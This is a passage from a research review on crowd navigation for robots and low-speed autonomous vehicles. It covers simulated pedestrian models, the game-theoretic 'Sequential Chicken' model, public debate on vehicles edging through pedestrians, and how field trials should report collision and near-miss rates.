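### Changing the simulated people

Researchers can measure how much a result depends on the simulated crowd by keeping the planner and changing the pedestrians. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, did this with a neural network that steers a robot directly, without searching a tree. They extracted pedestrians' movements from videos filmed by people walking through cities, and trained the network by trial and error among these replayed pedestrians. They also trained versions of it among pedestrians that react to the robot, using either a social-force model or Trajectron++, a learned predictor.

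They then tested each version on all three kinds of people, in 2,155 episodes from cities not in the training videos. The table gives the percentage of episodes that ended in a collision with a pedestrian.

| Trained among | Tested on recorded people | Tested on social-force people | Tested on Trajectron++ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded people | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Social-force people | 21.1 | 7.6 | 21.8 |
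| Trajectron++ people | 5.7 | 2.3 | 5.2 |

The network trained among simulated pedestrians that followed a social-force model collided in 7.6 per cent of episodes with the same kind of pedestrian and in 21.1 per cent with recorded pedestrians. Testing it only on the pedestrian model used in training would have underestimated its collision rate with recorded pedestrians almost threefold. All three versions had their lowest collision rates among social-force pedestrians, which are evidently the easiest to avoid.

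The three versions nevertheless rank in the same order in every column. They also ranked in that order in Arena, a separate simulator with its own reactive crowds, where the version trained on recorded people reached its goal in 81.2 per cent of 160 scenarios, the Trajectron++ version in 70.0 per cent and the social-force version in 58.1 per cent. The researchers then tested the two better versions on a four-legged robot in 20 scripted encounters each. The version trained on recorded people succeeded in 19 and the Trajectron++ version in 15. With so few trials, two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 9 per cent of the time, so the robot results only weakly support the simulated order.

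Rankings are less stable when the planners perform similarly or are ranked by inconvenience to pedestrians. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varied the temperament of the simulated crowd. The team gave a language model 600 invented personal profiles and asked how each person would respond to a robot in eight standard encounters. A fixed formula turned the answers into seven settings, including walking speed, preferred distance from the robot, reaction delay and willingness to yield. The team then replayed each of 312 episodes, set on pavements, at crossings and in bottlenecks, with eight different populations and three robot controllers, for a total of 7,488 runs.

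None of the controllers searches a belief tree. One avoids people only when a conflict is close, one pulls aside early and waits, and one uses the ORCA rule to share collision avoidance with pedestrians. In each physical setting, the team checked whether the ranking of each pair of controllers reversed from one population to another.

The cleanest comparison used the same 202 profiles twice, giving everyone a deadline the second time and changing nothing else. The deadlines reversed 8.6 per cent of the rankings by the robot's travel time, 22.4 per cent of those by average pedestrian delay, and 23.9 per cent of those by delay to the worst-affected tenth of pedestrians. Hurried pedestrians lost less time with the controllers that avoid late or share avoidance, and more with the one that pulls aside early. That controller gives pedestrians the most priority by design, but it had the highest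 rate of pedestrian collisions over all populations, at 5.4 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for late avoidance and 2.1 per cent for ORCA.

The ORCA controller caused the shortest average delay, 0.65 seconds per pedestrian, compared with 1.06 for early yielding and 1.25 for late avoidance. But ORCA also moved the simulated pedestrians in the main experiment, so some of its advantage may come from the robot and the crowd following compatible rules. When the team ran a subset of episodes with a different movement model for the pedestrians, rankings by average delay reversed in 35.2 per cent of comparisons instead of 10.5. Rankings by the robot's travel time hardly changed, with 2.4 per cent reversing instead of 3.2.

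Tan and colleagues stress that their populations are synthetic and not calibrated against real people's behaviour. The percentages therefore describe the effect of deadlines in their simulator, not on real pedestrians. The results are still relevant to the Singapore and Colorado studies, which report the vehicle's travel time, the more stable of these measures, but not how long pedestrians waited for the vehicle.

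### Ranking planners and measuring risk

Simulation is better at comparing planners than at measuring their performance, partly because two planners can face identical crowds. Suppose one planner collides in 12 of 300 crowds and another in 4, and both collide in 3 of the same crowds. Those three crowds don't help show which planner is better. Of the other ten crowds with a collision, only the first planner collided in nine and only the second in one. If the planners were equally safe, a split of nine to one or worse against the first would occur about 1 per cent of the time. This reasoning underlies McNemar's test, which *Physical AI* recommends for matched robot trials. On a real plaza, every run would bring a new crowd, and the differences between crowds would make the comparison less precise.

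A simulator can also run the same crowd without the vehicle. Tan and colleagues used this to calculate delay, subtracting the time each simulated person took without the robot from the time the same person took with it. Delay can't be calculated this way for real pedestrians because they can't repeat the same walk at the same moment without the robot.

The absolute numbers are much less trustworthy. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues checked their simulator by moving the robot's outline along the exact route of the person who had filmed each video. The simulator counted a collision with something in 28 per cent of episodes, and with a pedestrian in 21 per cent, though the people filming presumably didn't bump into anyone. The robot's outline is 0.7 metres long and 0.5 wide, and the positions come from depth estimates in ordinary video, so small errors turn close passes into collisions. The trained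 network collided far less often in the same simulator than the people filming did, but this is very unlikely to mean that it moves through crowds more safely than people do.

Simulations overstate a planner's danger when replayed pedestrians cannot step aside, and understate it when simulated pedestrians always do. A poor result among cooperative pedestrians is therefore more informative than a good one. Dynamic hybrid A* had seven collisions with simulated pedestrians whose movement rule made them get out of its way, which is a strong reason not to try it on a real plaza. The PORCA planner had no collisions with the same pedestrians, but this does not show how it would perform around someone who is looking at a phone and may not step aside.

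## How people behave towards a vehicle that may yield

The simulated pedestrians in these studies either ignored the vehicle or made room for it by a fixed rule, and none learned from one encounter to the next. A real person who crosses the same plaza every day will notice that the shuttle always stops, and may then walk in front of it without slowing down. A planner that models only a pedestrian's hidden destination can't account for this, because the pedestrian's next move depends partly on what the vehicle has done before.

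According to a UC Santa Cruz news article, Millard-Ball analyses crossing the street as a game of chicken between pedestrians and cars. Because automated vehicles are designed to be risk-averse, pedestrians in this analysis can step out with impunity. The resulting slower trips might discourage people from adopting the vehicles, though Millard-Ball also thinks the change could favour neighbourhoods designed around walking. Trautman's freezing robot stops because its planner ignores people's willingness to cooperate, whereas in Millard-Ball's analysis people have no reason to cooperate.

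### Sequential Chicken

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each would prefer the other to swerve, but both lose most if neither does. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) adapts the game into a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a vehicle and a pedestrian approach a point where their paths cross.

The model divides both paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, the two players simultaneously choose SLOW, which moves them one square, or FAST, which moves them two. They cannot stop, steer or signal. They crash if both are in the last two squares at the same time. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, explain that the crash zone has two squares so that a FAST move cannot jump over it.

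The model measures every cost in seconds. Going SLOW costs a little time, and the crash cost $U_{\text{crash}}$ is the amount of time a person would give up to avoid a crash. If the vehicle is $m$ squares from the crossing point and the pedestrian $n$ squares, the value of the game at turn $t$ is

$$V_t(m,n) = \underset{i,j \in \{1,2\}}{\operatorname{Nash}}\; V_{t+1}(m-i,\; n-j)$$

Here $i$ and $j$ are the numbers of squares that the vehicle and the pedestrian move. Their four combinations lead to four next games, whose values form a two-by-two game. "Nash" is the value of that two-by-two game at its Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. The calculation runs backwards from the end, as in a belief tree, but the pedestrian also chooses the best move.

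A simplified version shows why the solution involves chance. Suppose that a player who yields alone loses 1 second and the contest ends. If both yield or both insist, they face the same decision again, closer to the crossing point, and at the last decision a tie means a crash. Let $c$ be the expected cost of a tie and $p$ the probability that the other player yields. Yielding then costs $pc + (1-p)$ on average and insisting costs $(1-p)c$. Each player is willing to choose at random only if these are equal, which gives

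$$p = \frac{c-1}{2c-1}$$

At the last decision, $c$ is the crash cost, and at each earlier decision it is the expected cost of the next one. The table gives the resulting probability of yielding for two crash costs.

| Decisions left | Crash cost of 100 seconds | Crash cost of 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 22% | 0% |
| 6 | 42% | 0% |
| 4 | 48% | 4% |
| 3 | 49% | 16% |
| 2 | 49% | 31% |
| 1 | 50% | 40% |

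Players who fear a crash more start yielding earlier, so researchers can estimate the crash cost from people's behaviour. The chance that the contest ends in a crash is roughly $1/(2C-1)$, where $C$ is the crash cost in seconds. The chance is 0.5 per cent when the crash cost is 100 seconds and 20 per cent when it is 3 seconds. Reducing the chance to one in a million would require a crash cost of about 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days.

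Pedestrians consider yielding to a vehicle because there is a small chance of a crash. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) argue that a vehicle will make progress through a stream of pedestrians if it occasionally insists on going first, but never if it always gives way.

The simplified version also shows a weakness in the argument. A player who yields loses at least 1 second whatever the other player does, and in equilibrium a player who insists loses the same on average. The vehicle's expected loss is therefore never below 1 second, which is what it would lose by always yielding. It wins about half the contests, but the rare crashes cancel the time it saves. The game also has an equilibrium in which the vehicle always yields, the pedestrian always goes first and nobody crashes. Choosing the random strategy over that one requires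 another reason, such as a belief that the vehicle's passengers should not always be the ones to wait.

The two accounts of the model differ on what happens when a crash would hurt one player more than the other. Camara and Fox write that the more vulnerable player yields more often, while Soni and Fox write that the pedestrian yields as often as before and the vehicle yields less. In both accounts, the heavier vehicle goes first more often.

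### Twenty-seven volunteers and a very slow vehicle

Soni and Fox tested the model with a real vehicle, OpenPodcar2, which carries one passenger. It followed a straight path and predicted that the pedestrian would keep walking in a straight line. If the two would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time, it played Sequential Chicken, choosing between full and half speed every half second. The controller treated a crash as being as bad as a 100-second delay.

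For safety, the researchers limited the vehicle to 0.2 m/s. They also hid pedestrians from its obstacle detection, since its standard software would have avoided them. A person on board held down a switch that cut the power when released. To match the vehicle's low speed, volunteers had to place one foot on every floor tile, which made them walk about 3.5 times slower than normal.

Each of the 27 volunteers made 20 crossings. They were told that the vehicle used AI, that it might let them pass or try to go first, and that if the safety passenger had to intervene, they would count as "dead" and fail that crossing. Of 5,773 recorded data points, 572 were moments of conflict, when the vehicle and pedestrian were on course to collide. The pedestrian slowed immediately in 150 (26 per cent) of these and eventually went first in 57 per cent.

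The 57 per cent figure is weak evidence of who usually wins, because after each crossing the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. This produced more close contests, as Soni and Fox intended, but it also pushed the result towards an even split.

People were more likely to yield the closer they came to the crossing point. Between 4 metres and 1 metre away, the model fitted this pattern well with a crash cost of just 3 seconds. Within 1 metre, it predicted that about half would yield, but nearly everyone did. Few people got that close before yielding.

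People would not normally risk being run over to save 3 seconds, but at 0.2 m/s a collision would hardly hurt, and the volunteers knew that someone was ready to stop the vehicle. The model also counts being in the same box as a crash, so the 3 seconds may partly measure the discomfort of standing very close to a vehicle. The safety passenger made three emergency stops. The volunteers involved all said that they had been testing whether the passenger would react, and that they would have been less aggressive without that protection.

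How much people will do to avoid a crash seems to depend more on the setting than on any fixed attitude to risk. Camara and Fox report that in an earlier laboratory study, in which pairs of people walked towards each other, the best fit also valued avoiding a crash at around 3 seconds. In virtual reality, where a simulated car could hit participants without hurting them, they behaved as though avoiding a crash was worth almost unlimited time. A controller tuned to the laboratory figure would greatly overestimate how long people on a road hold out before yielding.

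The good fit is also only weak evidence that people reason as the model assumes. A person who slows when a vehicle gets close would produce a similar rising curve, and Soni and Fox accept that other models might fit better. They also fitted the curve assuming that the vehicle and the pedestrian had the same crash cost, although the vehicle's was 100 seconds and the people's seemed to be 3.

More importantly for the dispute over yielding, the experiment had no comparison vehicle that always gave way. It shows that people sometimes yield to a vehicle that does not always give way, but not how many would have yielded to one that does. Each volunteer also met the vehicle for less than an hour, so the experiment does not show whether people learn to exploit a vehicle over weeks.

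### Warnings for distracted walkers

Sequential Chicken leaves out signals, and Fox and colleagues suggest that adding them could lower the chance of a collision. In *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments*, Del Re, Certad and colleagues (2025) tested warnings with ten participants on a university campus in Linz, Austria. A remotely controlled robot, confined to a fixed track, stood in for an automated tram.

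Participants walked between signs while answering trivia questions on a phone, once with music playing through headphones and once without. When they entered a zone in front of the robot, they got a sound from the robot, a message in the trivia app, both, or neither. The researchers chose the warning at random and sometimes withheld it, so that people would not get used to it.

The team analysed 184 encounters. Participants stopped for the robot in 3 of the 87 encounters without a warning (3 per cent) and in 15 of the 82 with one (18 per cent). Both percentages exclude the 15 encounters in which the robot warned people wearing headphones only by sound, because participants later reported that they could not always hear it.

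For people who crossed in front, the team measured the time between the person leaving the track and the robot arriving at that spot. This gap averaged 2.97 seconds without a warning and 3.41 with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The warning significantly lengthened the gap for people wearing headphones but made no clear difference for those without them, possibly because they could hear the robot coming.

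The 97 per cent of people who did not give way to the robot were not necessarily refusing to. Most of them crossed with about 3 seconds to spare, so they may have had no reason to stop. The team also dropped three encounters in which pedestrians or other obstacles forced the robot to stop, and people may have been competing with the robot for space in some of those. With ten participants, one or two who always heeded the warning could account for much of the rise from 3 to 18 per cent. Del Re and colleagues noticed large differences between people, some of whom always stopped while others ignored the robot whatever it did. This supports designing planners to infer each person's willingness to yield instead of assuming an average.

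### What people expect of a cart in a crowd

How a vehicle should behave also depends on what people find acceptable. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021) surveyed 116 people online in the United States and Canada. Participants saw sketches of an autonomous golf cart, with a top speed of about 15 km/h, in nine situations in a shopping mall or airport. Half imagined being a pedestrian near the cart, and half imagined riding in it.

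When a group was walking ahead of the cart, participants rated following the group as safer than asking to pass. Passengers trusted the cart less if it asked. When a pedestrian crossed the cart's path at right angles, participants rated stopping or slowing as safer than swerving without changing speed. If the cart went first, they felt safer when it signalled its intention with lights and sound. They also preferred it to stop completely for a child.

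The survey's swerving cart kept its speed. A joint planner can steer and slow down together, but the survey did not offer that combination, so the preference for slowing over swerving does not necessarily favor path-first planning.

The two groups disagreed about a cart stuck behind a single pedestrian. Most of those imagining themselves as passengers wanted the cart to stay behind, and eleven of them explained that it should not rely on people getting out of its way. Most of those imagining themselves as the pedestrian said they would move aside. Their most common reasons were unease at being followed and fear that the cart might hit them.

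Planners such as PORCA simulate people who make room for the vehicle. The survey suggests that real people may do so too, but partly because the vehicle frightens them. A planner that learns only that people move aside would count such an encounter as a success. The evidence is limited to what people said about sketches, which could not convey speed, noise or the size of the cart. Golchoubian and colleagues could not run in-person trials during the pandemic, and they describe the resulting norms as tentative.

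### People who test the vehicle

Field observations somewhat support the claim that people take advantage of automated vehicles. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) describes an automated shuttle that ran between two stops at an indoor trade fair for three days, with a safety driver on board. Its route crossed a pedestrian walkway where traffic lights turned red for pedestrians only when the shuttle was near.

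In 208 crossings the researchers analysed, pedestrians walked against the red light 65 times during a total of about 64 minutes of red. Some incidents delayed the shuttle by more than 40 seconds. The researchers thought most of these pedestrians were knowingly testing what the shuttle would do.

Visitors to a trade fair are probably more curious about new machines than commuters are, and a shuttle indoors looks less dangerous than one on a street. The researchers inferred people's motives by watching them. They had no human-driven shuttle for comparison, and people also cross against red lights in front of ordinary cars, so the count does not show how much of the behaviour the automation caused. Curiosity may also fade with familiarity, whereas people who learn that they can always go first may do it more often.

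The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission reported in 2018 that earlier trials had produced many examples of people stepping in front of automated vehicles. Drivers may also exploit these vehicles. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found, in an online experiment with a simplified driving task, that people took the right of way from self-driving cars, and that they did so again less often when the car adapted its driving to punish them. The experiment concerned drivers, who risk far less in a collision than pedestrians do.

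### Should a vehicle ever insist?

The two Law Commissions asked the public whether highly automated vehicles should ever be programmed to "edge through" pedestrians, so that anyone who did not move would face some chance of injury. They pointed out that a human driver with the right of way may sometimes edge forward, but should not when, for instance, people are standing around a casualty in the road. An automated system may not see the difference at once, as a person would.

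The Scottish Law Commission reports that about 60 of the 125 people and organisations who addressed the question were strongly opposed, and about 30 argued in favour, mostly with restrictions. The respondents chose to reply, so the numbers do not measure public opinion.

Fox made the strongest argument for letting vehicles edge through pedestrians. Fox argued that other road users will learn that a completely safe vehicle always stops, so it must be able to carry out a credible threat, even if it almost never does. The threat could be something unpleasant short of a collision. Wayve, a British developer of self-driving software, expected that vehicles would need to edge through in most city centres because of how people already behave. The law firm Mills & Reeve thought that anyone who steps in front of a vehicle when they should not can expect some risk, as they would with a human driver.

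Opponents objected most to who would bear that risk. A vehicle that relies on people moving aside endangers those who do not see or hear it, or cannot move quickly. The charity DeafblindUK would accept edging only if sensors stopped the vehicle before it touched them. Sustrans, a walking and cycling charity, saw the proposal as another sign that cars dominate transport policy. The trade fair illustrates another difficulty, since a vehicle would have to distinguish someone testing it from someone who has not noticed it.

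Camara and Fox concede much of this. They call deliberately provoking an occasional crash "undesirable and unethical", and warn that courts might treat a death caused by a deliberate programming decision as premeditated. They propose replacing rare collisions with frequent small penalties, such as coming uncomfortably close to pedestrians. This builds on proxemics, the study of the distances people like to keep from one another, in which the personal zone runs from 0.45 to 1.2 metres. Other suggested penalties include sounding a horn and spraying water. Camara and Fox accept that the legal status of even these milder measures is unclear.

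Smaller penalties, such as the discomfort of being close to someone, also change the game. The vehicle has no penalty for coming close to a pedestrian unless its designers add one. If they don't, its best strategy is always to refuse to yield, and a pedestrian who dislikes the closeness will always yield. By choosing the size of this penalty, which pedestrians never see, the designers would be trading passengers' time against pedestrians' comfort.

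With a belief-tree planner, the vehicle can treat each person's willingness to make room as a hidden variable, creep forward and observe the response. At 0.3 m/s, with a delay of a third of a second and braking at 3 m/s², it can stop within 12 centimetres, so it can do this without threatening anyone with a collision. For example, the planner may start with a probability of 0.5 that the person ahead is cooperative, and assume that a cooperative person steps aside within a second with probability 0.8 and an uncooperative one with probability 0.1. If the person has not moved after one second, the probability that they are cooperative falls to 0.18, and after two seconds to 0.05. The vehicle can then wait or look for a way round.

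In Sequential Chicken, the pedestrian yields because of the chance of a crash and would have no reason to yield without it, whereas in a belief-tree planner, collision risk only lowers a plan's score. Apollo Vehicle Safety, a consultancy that replied to the Law Commissions, drew a similar distinction between edging forward to encourage people to move and deliberately allowing contact.

If the pedestrian model predicts that people move aside when a vehicle comes close, the search will find faster plans that involve driving close to them. PORCA assumes that people do nearly all of the avoiding just before contact, so a planner using it could pressure pedestrians even though nobody designed it to. A penalty for moving within 1 metre of anyone, like the one Gupta and colleagues use, would prevent this, but it would also stop the vehicle from creeping through a crowd as dense as the one on the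 Singapore plaza. Allowing contact only when the vehicle is stationary, as not-at-fault rules do, would also keep it from getting through if the crowd never opens.

Draft rules in Britain leave some room for edging forward. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) proposes that self-driving vehicles should behave predictably, be considerate around pedestrians and avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. A vehicle that randomly refuses to yield would fit badly with the first principle, and one that relies on pedestrians reacting quickly would fit badly with the third. A vehicle that creeps forward slowly, signals clearly and stops reliably could satisfy all three.

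People can also learn that a creeping vehicle always stops, so creeping does not remove the original objection. A planner could track how many people give way each month and use that number as its starting belief. Its forecasts would then stay accurate, but if the number kept falling, it would predict longer waits.

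## What trials in real crowds show about safety

Trials in public places test a planner among people who don't follow programmed rules. They are the most realistic tests a research team can run before a vehicle goes into service, but most have been short, and reports on the earliest ones gave no counts.

### The Singapore plaza, 2015 to 2018

Bai and colleagues report extensive tests of their golf cart on the plaza at the National University of Singapore, and describe two runs. In the phone-call run, the cart kept slowing even after standing still had become the pedestrian's most likely intention, and it accelerated past only once little doubt remained. A reactive controller would also have slowed for someone so close, but it would have kept slowing as the gap shrank, because it cannot distinguish a person who intends to stay put from one who is about to walk on. The cart's belief about the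 pedestrian's intention therefore changed its behaviour in a way that distance alone could not, though this is only one case, which the team chose as an illustration.

In the other run, the cart drove among almost 30 people and changed its route as well as its speed. When most of the crowd was on one side of the plaza, the path planner switched to a less congested path. The speed planner considered only the six nearest people, so the others could influence the drive only through the choice of path.

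Bai and colleagues do not report how many runs they made, how far the cart drove, or how often the emergency brake cut in at 0.5 metres. Luo and colleagues write that they tested their scooter "multiple times" on a campus plaza with nearly one person per square metre, and that it avoided the pedestrians in all trials. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials, which they do not report. The exact form of the rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper bound on the collision rate of about one in four trials after ten without a collision, and about 3 per cent after a hundred.

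Cai and colleagues ran their parallel search, HyP-DESPOT, on a vehicle with the same sensors, computer and top speed. They report that it drove safely, efficiently and smoothly among many pedestrians, but again they give no figures. The search was allowed 0.3 seconds per decision on the vehicle, three times as long as in their simulations, but it ran on a much less powerful graphics processor.

Cai and colleagues' planner modeled pedestrians as walking straight to their destinations, while Luo and colleagues' planner used PORCA. In simulation, this difference changed the average trip time by 31 seconds. Both planners drove well on the plaza, but neither team published travel times, so the trials do not show whether the better pedestrian model made any difference among real people.

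The runs by Bai and colleagues showed that a belief-tree search could keep up with a moving crowd, which many roboticists doubted in 2015. They also showed that localisation, pedestrian tracking, belief updates, planning and control could work together on a moving vehicle. A planner that was too slow or constantly lost track of people would have failed within minutes, so a few good runs are strong evidence against such faults. They are only weak evidence against faults that occur rarely.

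### Seven kilometres in Munich

*Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) reports more numbers from a deployment a decade later, in which a 20-kilogram, four-wheeled robot drove around the Technical University of Munich's city campus. The robot's planner, SICNav (Safe and Interactive Crowd Navigation), is a predictive controller that plans two seconds ahead.

Unlike most predictive controllers, SICNav includes people's reactions to the robot in its optimisation. Each person's predicted velocity must be the one ORCA would choose for them given the robot's planned position, so changing the robot's plan changes the predicted movements of the people around it. SICNav can therefore choose a route that works only if someone steps aside, which a planner with fixed predictions cannot do. However, it takes each person's intended velocity from their latest observed movement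 and keeps no probabilities over destinations. To shorten the calculation, it models only the two people with the shortest time to a collision and treats everyone else as a fixed obstacle.

The team drove the robot in three areas and published these figures, here with takeovers also expressed per 100 metres:

| Area | Time | Distance | People detected, on average | Manual takeovers | Takeovers per 100 m | Average solve time |
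|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus centre | 57 min | 3.75 km | 3.1 | 20 | 0.53 | 0.114 s |
| Pavements | 37 min | 2.02 km | 2.7 | 27 | 1.34 | 0.100 s |
| Indoors | 18 min | 0.96 km | 2.5 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.102 s |
| All | 112 min | 6.73 km | | 49 | 0.73 | |

A person took over from the robot about once every two and a quarter minutes. This rate is weak evidence of how the robot behaved around people, because Samavi and colleagues believe that steps caused the high rate on the pavements. The robot could not detect a step down and sometimes tried to drive off the kerb. The figures from the campus centre fit this explanation, since it had more people than the pavements but fewer than half as many takeovers per 100 metres. The team does not give a cause for each takeover, so readers cannot tell how many involved a pedestrian. It also does not report collisions or close passes.

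The solve times are adequate but leave little to spare. On a laptop with 24 processor cores, the average solve took a tenth of a second or slightly more in every area. Solves took longest in the campus centre, where the robot detected the most people. Samavi and colleagues call these times acceptable because they are shorter than the quarter-second steps in the plan, but they also report replanning ten times a second, which leaves a tenth of a second for each solve.

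These crowds were also sparse. Treating all but two people as fixed obstacles makes little difference when the robot detects only three. Among the 30 people on the Singapore plaza, the robot would plan as if nearly everyone were standing still.

A planner's advantage in the laboratory may also disappear in the field. In earlier tests, where a motion-capture system supplied everyone's position, SICNav outperformed a controller that assumes constant velocities. The team then simulated a corridor 1.75 metres wide with three people, ran 200 scenarios with each method, and added random errors to the measured positions and velocities. The differences between the methods shrank once the standard deviation of the errors passed 0.03.

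Samavi and colleagues describe their field results as preliminary. They planned to compare SICNav with other planners on the street and to test it in Toronto and central Munich. No later version with that comparison seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Museums, pavements and laboratories in 2026

In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot crossed the same part of a science museum 20 times on a crowded holiday, often with around ten people nearby. The team observed no collisions and no freezing. The robot looks for a group of pedestrians who are already moving in a useful direction and follows them. A trained network picks the point to follow, and a predictive controller steers towards it at up to 1 m/s. Choosing the point took about 5 milliseconds, and planning the movement took about 150 milliseconds.

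Twenty crossings without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent. In the team's own simulations on the ETH and UCY recordings, the same planner had no collisions when the simulated pedestrians reacted to the robot. When the pedestrians replayed their recorded paths and ignored the robot, the planner collided in 12 per cent of episodes. If the collision rate in the museum had also been 12 per cent, the chance of 20 crossings without a collision would still have been about 8 per cent.

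A supervisor also walked with the robot in the museum, holding a handle with a touch sensor, and the robot drove itself only while somebody held on. *HiCrowd* states that the experiment would not have been permitted otherwise. Visitors may have made room for the supervisor as much as for the robot, so the result may not carry over to a robot travelling alone.

*AURA* (2026) assumes a human is available to help and measures how much help the robot needs. Its wheeled robot covered 16 pavement routes, about 2.8 kilometres in total, while a person supervised and took control when necessary. The robot could complete every route with that help, so completing them doesn't show how well the planner works. *AURA* therefore reports emergency interventions per 100 metres and the share of the operation carried out by a human. Its system needed less help on both measures than the three alternatives tested.

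Other 2026 trials are demonstrations. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports one collision-free run through an exhibition hall, but states that the run does not establish statistical superiority and that larger field studies are still needed. In *Think Fast and Far* (2026), a POMDP planner guided an indoor robot past one pedestrian, who crossed a laboratory at a roughly constant speed. The team compared it with two other planners "in a few trials". Using the one without POMDP planning, the robot drove straight on and bumped into the pedestrian. Using the other, it took a long detour and ran into some tables.

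A scripted pedestrian can repeat the same walk for each planner, so even a small comparison is informative. But the script also removes most of what makes real pedestrians difficult, such as changing speed or stopping to take a phone call.

### Comparing planners when the crowd never recurs

A fair comparison of planners requires many runs and an unbiased way of assigning a planner to each run, but the crowds do not have to be identical.

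*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, the study behind Trautman's argument for cooperation, tested a robot on 6-metre trips through lunchtime crowds in a university cafeteria. Over about three months, Trautman, Ma and colleagues attempted around 800 runs and completed 488. Four planners controlled the robot in some runs, and six people drove it by remote control in others as a benchmark. An operator stopped the robot whenever it was within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, and the team counted each run stopped this way as unsafe.

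The planner that assumed no cooperation was unsafe in 80 of 126 runs (63 per cent), and the best cooperative planner was unsafe in 21 of 108 (19 per cent). But the cooperative planner ran more often in sparse crowds. When the runs are divided into eight groups by crowd density, 74 of its 108 runs fall in the three sparsest groups, compared with 52 of the other planner's 126. Weighting the cooperative planner's unsafe rate in each group by the other planner's mix of crowds raises its overall rate to about 32 per cent. The other planner's rate is then about twice as high instead of three times, and the difference is still far too large to be due to chance.

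Other limitations of the study are harder to correct. The operator had to judge whether anyone was making progress. The operator also stayed within a few metres of the robot, which the team accepts probably influenced the crowd. Around 300 attempted runs are missing from the results, which could shift the comparison if more of them came from one planner than another. The robot received people's positions from ceiling cameras, so the trial did not test onboard sensing.

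Some of the most useful findings were unrelated to planning. Diners could hardly see the robot's first body, a camera and a laptop at about waist height, once the density passed 0.3 people per square metre. The team gave it arms, a head and a sun hat, and people responded well. A crowd simulator in which everyone sees the robot would not have shown this problem, nor would one with a flat floor have shown the Munich robot's trouble with kerbs.

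Safety figures can also mislead without travel times. The reactive planner in the cafeteria was always safe, by design, but made no progress through crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre. If the trial had reported only unsafe runs, this planner would have ranked first.

A comparison of this kind would have been feasible on the Singapore plaza. If the near-miss rates that Bai and colleagues found in simulation for their planner and the reactive controller were rates per run and also held on the real plaza, about 800 runs with each planner would give an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant difference. That is about 20 hours of driving at the simulated trip times, with a coin toss before each run to decide which planner to use. Collisions are much rarer than near misses, so comparing collision rates would take many more runs.

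### How many hours a collision rate takes

Suppose a vehicle has 200 encounters with pedestrians an hour, or one every 18 seconds, and its developers want to show that it hits someone in fewer than one encounter per million. By the rule of three, they need 3 million encounters in a row without a collision:

$$\frac{3}{10^{-6}} = 3{,}000{,}000 \text{ encounters}, \qquad \frac{3{,}000{,}000}{200} = 15{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

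One vehicle driving eight hours a day would take just over five years to complete the required encounters. If it had a single collision during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million encounters, or 23,700 hours. Any substantial change to the software would restart the count.

The target in this example is not strict. At one collision per million encounters, a vehicle would hit somebody every 5,000 hours, or about every 20 months in daily service.

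The published trials are much smaller than this. If the Munich robot had met people at the same rate of 200 an hour and touched none of them, it would have had about 370 encounters in its 112 minutes. That record would be compatible with a collision in 0.8 per cent of encounters, which is 8,000 times the target rate.

A fleet of fifty vehicles working eight hours a day could collect 15,000 hours in less than six weeks. Tour-guide robots at Switzerland's national exhibition in 2002 ran for more than 13,000 hours in five months, although they moved at only about 0.1 m/s on average. In the fifth week, heat caused laser scanners to fail, and the obstacle-avoidance software kept using the last scan it had received until the robot hit an object. A trial of a few hours would almost certainly have missed that fault.

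Near misses accumulate much faster than collisions. If one encounter in a thousand produced a near miss, 500 hours of driving would yield about 100 of them, enough to estimate their rate to within about 20 per cent. But converting that rate into a collision rate requires knowing how many near misses occur per collision, which nobody can measure until collisions happen.

Results from even a very long trial apply only to the conditions it covered. The Singapore vehicles drove at no more than 1.5 m/s, and the Munich robot averaged 1 m/s. With a delay of a third of a second and braking at 3 m/s², a vehicle needs half a metre to stop from 1 m/s and 4 metres from 4 m/s. At the higher speed, a planner has to predict people's movements much further ahead, where its forecasts are worse, and a collision at that speed would involve 16 times the kinetic energy.

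The Singapore and Munich papers also do not mention driving in rain or meeting children. Both could affect sensing before any planning takes place. The scooter, for example, detected people with a lidar mounted on top. If that lidar scans a single horizontal plane, as the lidars in the team's simulator do, a child whose head is below that plane would not appear in its readings.

Teams cannot easily fill these gaps with staged experiments, because the situations that matter most are those where someone could be hurt. Soni and Fox, whose volunteers met a vehicle moving at 0.2 m/s, describe a general trade-off between realism and safety in such experiments.

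### What a trial should report

Researchers should first report the number of encounters and define what counts as one, such as any person coming within 3 metres of the moving vehicle. Distance and hours are poor substitutes because the number of encounters per kilometre or hour depends on how crowded the place is. The Munich robot detected about three people at a time, while the Singapore scooter drove among nearly one person per square metre, so an hour of one trial is not comparable with an hour of the other. The count should include encounters from abandoned runs, and researchers should explain why they abandoned each run.

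The definition of a near miss needs distance and speed thresholds that suit the vehicle. Bai and colleagues counted only close passes at more than 1.0 m/s. That was the scooter's top speed, so none of its passes could have counted as a near miss. Teams can avoid this problem by publishing the smallest distance in each encounter and the vehicle's speed at that moment, so that readers can apply their own thresholds.

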